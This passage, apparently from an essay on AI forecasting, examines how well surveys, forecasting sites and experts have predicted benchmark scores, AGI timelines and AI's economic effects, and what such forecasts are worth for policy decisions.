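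If scores on individual questions typically vary by about 0.2, chance alone could easily move the average over only 64 questions by 0.025. The community's forecasts were therefore probably better than always answering 50%, but it is uncertain by how much. Many of these questions also predate ChatGPT, so the score may not describe today's much larger community.

Questions with numerical answers can show whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated the speed of progress, which a Brier score doesn't. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on another site, Hypermind, of the best test scores AI would reach by June 2022. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

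| Test | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters expected too little progress on the two language tests and slightly too much on the image test. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters later also underestimated progress on several tests. On Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, forecasters have so far expected too much progress, since their median date of October 2025 passed without a result. Companies compete to publish high test scores, but they gain little from running the four tests in that question.

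### Surveys before 2016

Older surveys can't be scored either, but they can be used to test the common complaint that experts always put human-level AI about 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat this complaint in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and their own survey from 2012 and 2013 seems to support it. Half of the respondents gave 2040 or earlier as the year by which a machine would have an even chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

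The mix of people in their sample made the date earlier. Of 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks, and that group's median was 2040. The other three groups, one of which consisted of 29 of the hundred most cited researchers in AI, had medians of 2048 or 2050. The event they were asked about is also easier to achieve than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, which probably explains part of the jump to 2061 three years later.

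| Answers given in | Who answered | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | 2045 (Nobel-level research) | 36 |
| 2011 | 35 people at another conference | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | AI researchers, some of them from the 2016 survey | 2060 | 41 |
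| 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2042 | 18 |

The 2019 row comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which asked about "every or almost every task". Because the definitions differ, only the AI Impacts rows are strictly comparable. Still, the forecast wait ranges from 18 to 45 years and has fallen in every survey since 2016, so researchers are not just giving the same number of years each time someone asks.

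Two earlier polls also contradict the complaint. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 100 said in more than fifty years or never. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie described in 1973, only 1% chose ten years. The 17% who chose twenty years were wrong, but more people chose fifty years or longer.

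The complaint fits individual public predictions better. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 such predictions, which found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is good evidence that expertise did not help much. But people who volunteer a prediction in a book or an interview may hold unusually strong views, while a survey also reaches people who would never have published a date.

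Some early forecasters who expected AGI fairly soon still predicted that particular abilities would arrive later than they did. The 21 people at the 2009 conference, who had a professional interest in AGI arriving early, gave AI an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040 and a third-grade school exam by 2030. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, and language models could answer most third-grade questions before that.

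### What a stable date means

Researchers surveyed in 2016, 2019 and 2022 put human-level AI at 2061, 2060 and 2060, respectively. The similar dates don't show that the forecast was very reliable, or that researchers had learned nothing in six years.

As on Metaculus, the median should move later with each year that passes without the event. The 2016 forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10%, so the chance by 2022 might have been 7%. Since HLMI had not arrived by then, the new median should be the year when the old curve reaches 53.5%, halfway between 7% and 100%. The curve rises by about one percentage point a year there, so the median should have moved about three years later, to 2064. The actual median was 2060, so respondents had become slightly more optimistic about how soon HLMI would arrive, even though their date hardly changed.

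A stable date suggests that overall AI progress didn't surprise researchers much in those years. It doesn't show that the date is right, because people with no good way to estimate a date can also give the same answer every year, perhaps by remembering a published figure or choosing a round number. The date then moved 13 years earlier within 14 months, so its six years of stability didn't mean researchers were sure of it.

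### From a few years to a few decades

There is little direct evidence on whether people who forecast well over one to three years also forecast well over decades. Levermore looked for such evidence and found none either way. In the best-known study of expert forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

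Tetlock and three colleagues returned to the problem in 2023, using forecasts experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. So expertise can remain useful for decades, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly.

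A good record of forecasting test scores is also evidence of only one of the skills needed to forecast AGI. Forecasters can predict when AI will reach 90% on a test mainly by estimating how fast scores are rising. To predict when AGI will arrive, they also have to estimate how much further AI must improve, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

Even a small error in the first estimate grows with time. Someone who overestimates the pace of progress by 30% will predict an event that is two years away about five and a half months too early, and could still look excellent on a two-year record. The same forecaster will predict an event that is twenty years away more than four and a half years too early.

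In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers were nearly right about the number of tasks that AI would be able to do by 2023. The surveys' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) still moved 19 years earlier by 2024.

There are some reasons for optimism about forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that averaging many people's forecasts usually beats picking one person's at random. Both points support forecasts of quantities such as computing power, but they are less helpful for estimating how much computing power a machine needs to do a surgeon's job.

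### Test scores and the economy

Forecasters could easily underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating its effect on the economy. Once researchers publish a test, companies start working to beat it, so scores can rise much faster than general ability. When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, and three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options from the test 57% of the time, which suggests its training data may have included some of the questions. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict the companies' effort, and perhaps the leaked questions, as well as the technology.

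Economic effects depend on many people who have no such incentive. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the process into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He argues that the last stage takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where coding agents are already common.

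His main example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they moved power where it was needed and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took about forty years, because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

People who use AI may also overestimate how much it helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect now, but forecasters who rely on users' impressions can still make the same mistake. Research on Danish workers found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market through early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT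 came out.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. AI became very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also do many other things. One famous example doesn't establish a general bias toward predicting change too early, and revenue is an exception, since the leading AI company's revenue has recently grown about tenfold a year.

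Narayanan's argument may also fail for much more capable systems. He accepts that a break with the past is possible, for instance if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Some people who expect fast adoption think very capable AI could adapt itself to each workplace and remove many of the obstacles that slowed the spread of electricity. Today's productivity figures can't settle this, because nobody has yet observed such a system at work.

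Slow adoption can delay transformative AI, though not high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A forecaster who moves the date of transformative AI earlier because test scores have beaten expectations corrects for underestimating those scores but not for misjudging how quickly AI is adopted.

### The case against relying on the dates

Forecasters usually start from similar events in the past. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance that a house will burn down from how often similar houses do. AGI has no such group of past events. The industrial revolution is one possible comparison, but it happened only once, and its machines didn't design better machines. Other comparisons include electricity, earlier failed predictions about AI and the growth of computing power, but each gives a different date, and no past result shows which is best.

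Sarma and colleagues describe a more basic objection, that AGI may not be a single threshold. AI can program expertly and still fail at simple physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. This makes progress hard to measure, but it doesn't make every forecast meaningless. A definition that covers all tasks is still coherent, although AI may take a long time to meet it.

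Grace and colleagues admit that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and they treat the effects of question wording as a sign that the answers are unreliable. Respondents in 2023 had typically worked in their area of AI for only five years, and most had never seen one of their own twenty-year forecasts reach its target date. Nobody has shown whether the respondents' knowledge of AI matters more for predicting AGI than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

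Averaging many answers helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 1,580 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to five. Even with a correlation of 0.05, it is only about 20. AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same news, so a correlation of this size is quite plausible.

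It is less clear that forecasters copy one another. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", yet respondents' dates were decades apart. Many of them evidently didn't know what their colleagues thought, so they couldn't have been copying their colleagues' forecasts.

Copying is a bigger concern among people who forecast AGI regularly, because they read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives. They still rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, because it appears in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models. That rating seems too high. The AI Impacts and Metaculus dates both moved much earlier after ChatGPT came out, and two groups reacting to the same event don't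 provide independent evidence. The low rating that Sarma and colleagues give to specific dates is easier to defend.

Forecasts can also affect the outcome. Predictions that AGI will arrive soon attract money and talented people, which may speed it up, but they may also lead governments to slow it down. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. An AGI forecast might therefore prove accurate partly because people believed it.

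### Whether some guess is unavoidable

Grace responds to such criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy always depends on guesses about the future. A ministry designing a school curriculum for children who will start work in 2042 assumes something about what AI will do by then, even if nobody writes the assumption down. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

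People who ignore the question until better evidence arrives are still planning as if AI will stay roughly as it is. That is also a forecast, and the record of the past ten years gives little reason to prefer it. But needing a guess doesn't show that the survey's guess is much better than a rough one. On the 2016 tasks, researchers' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every task the same probability.

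How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on precautions that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2040. The precautions are worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put that chance at a little over 20%, and AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of HLMI by then at nearly 50%. Both groups could be badly wrong and the precautions would still be worth buying. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

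If the precautions cost $8 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. The government would buy them if it trusted the AI Impacts survey and refuse if it trusted the panel. The two forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, and the government could resolve that part by deciding which event would cause the damage. To resolve the rest, it would have to know which group forecasts better over fifteen years, and neither group has been making these forecasts for that long.
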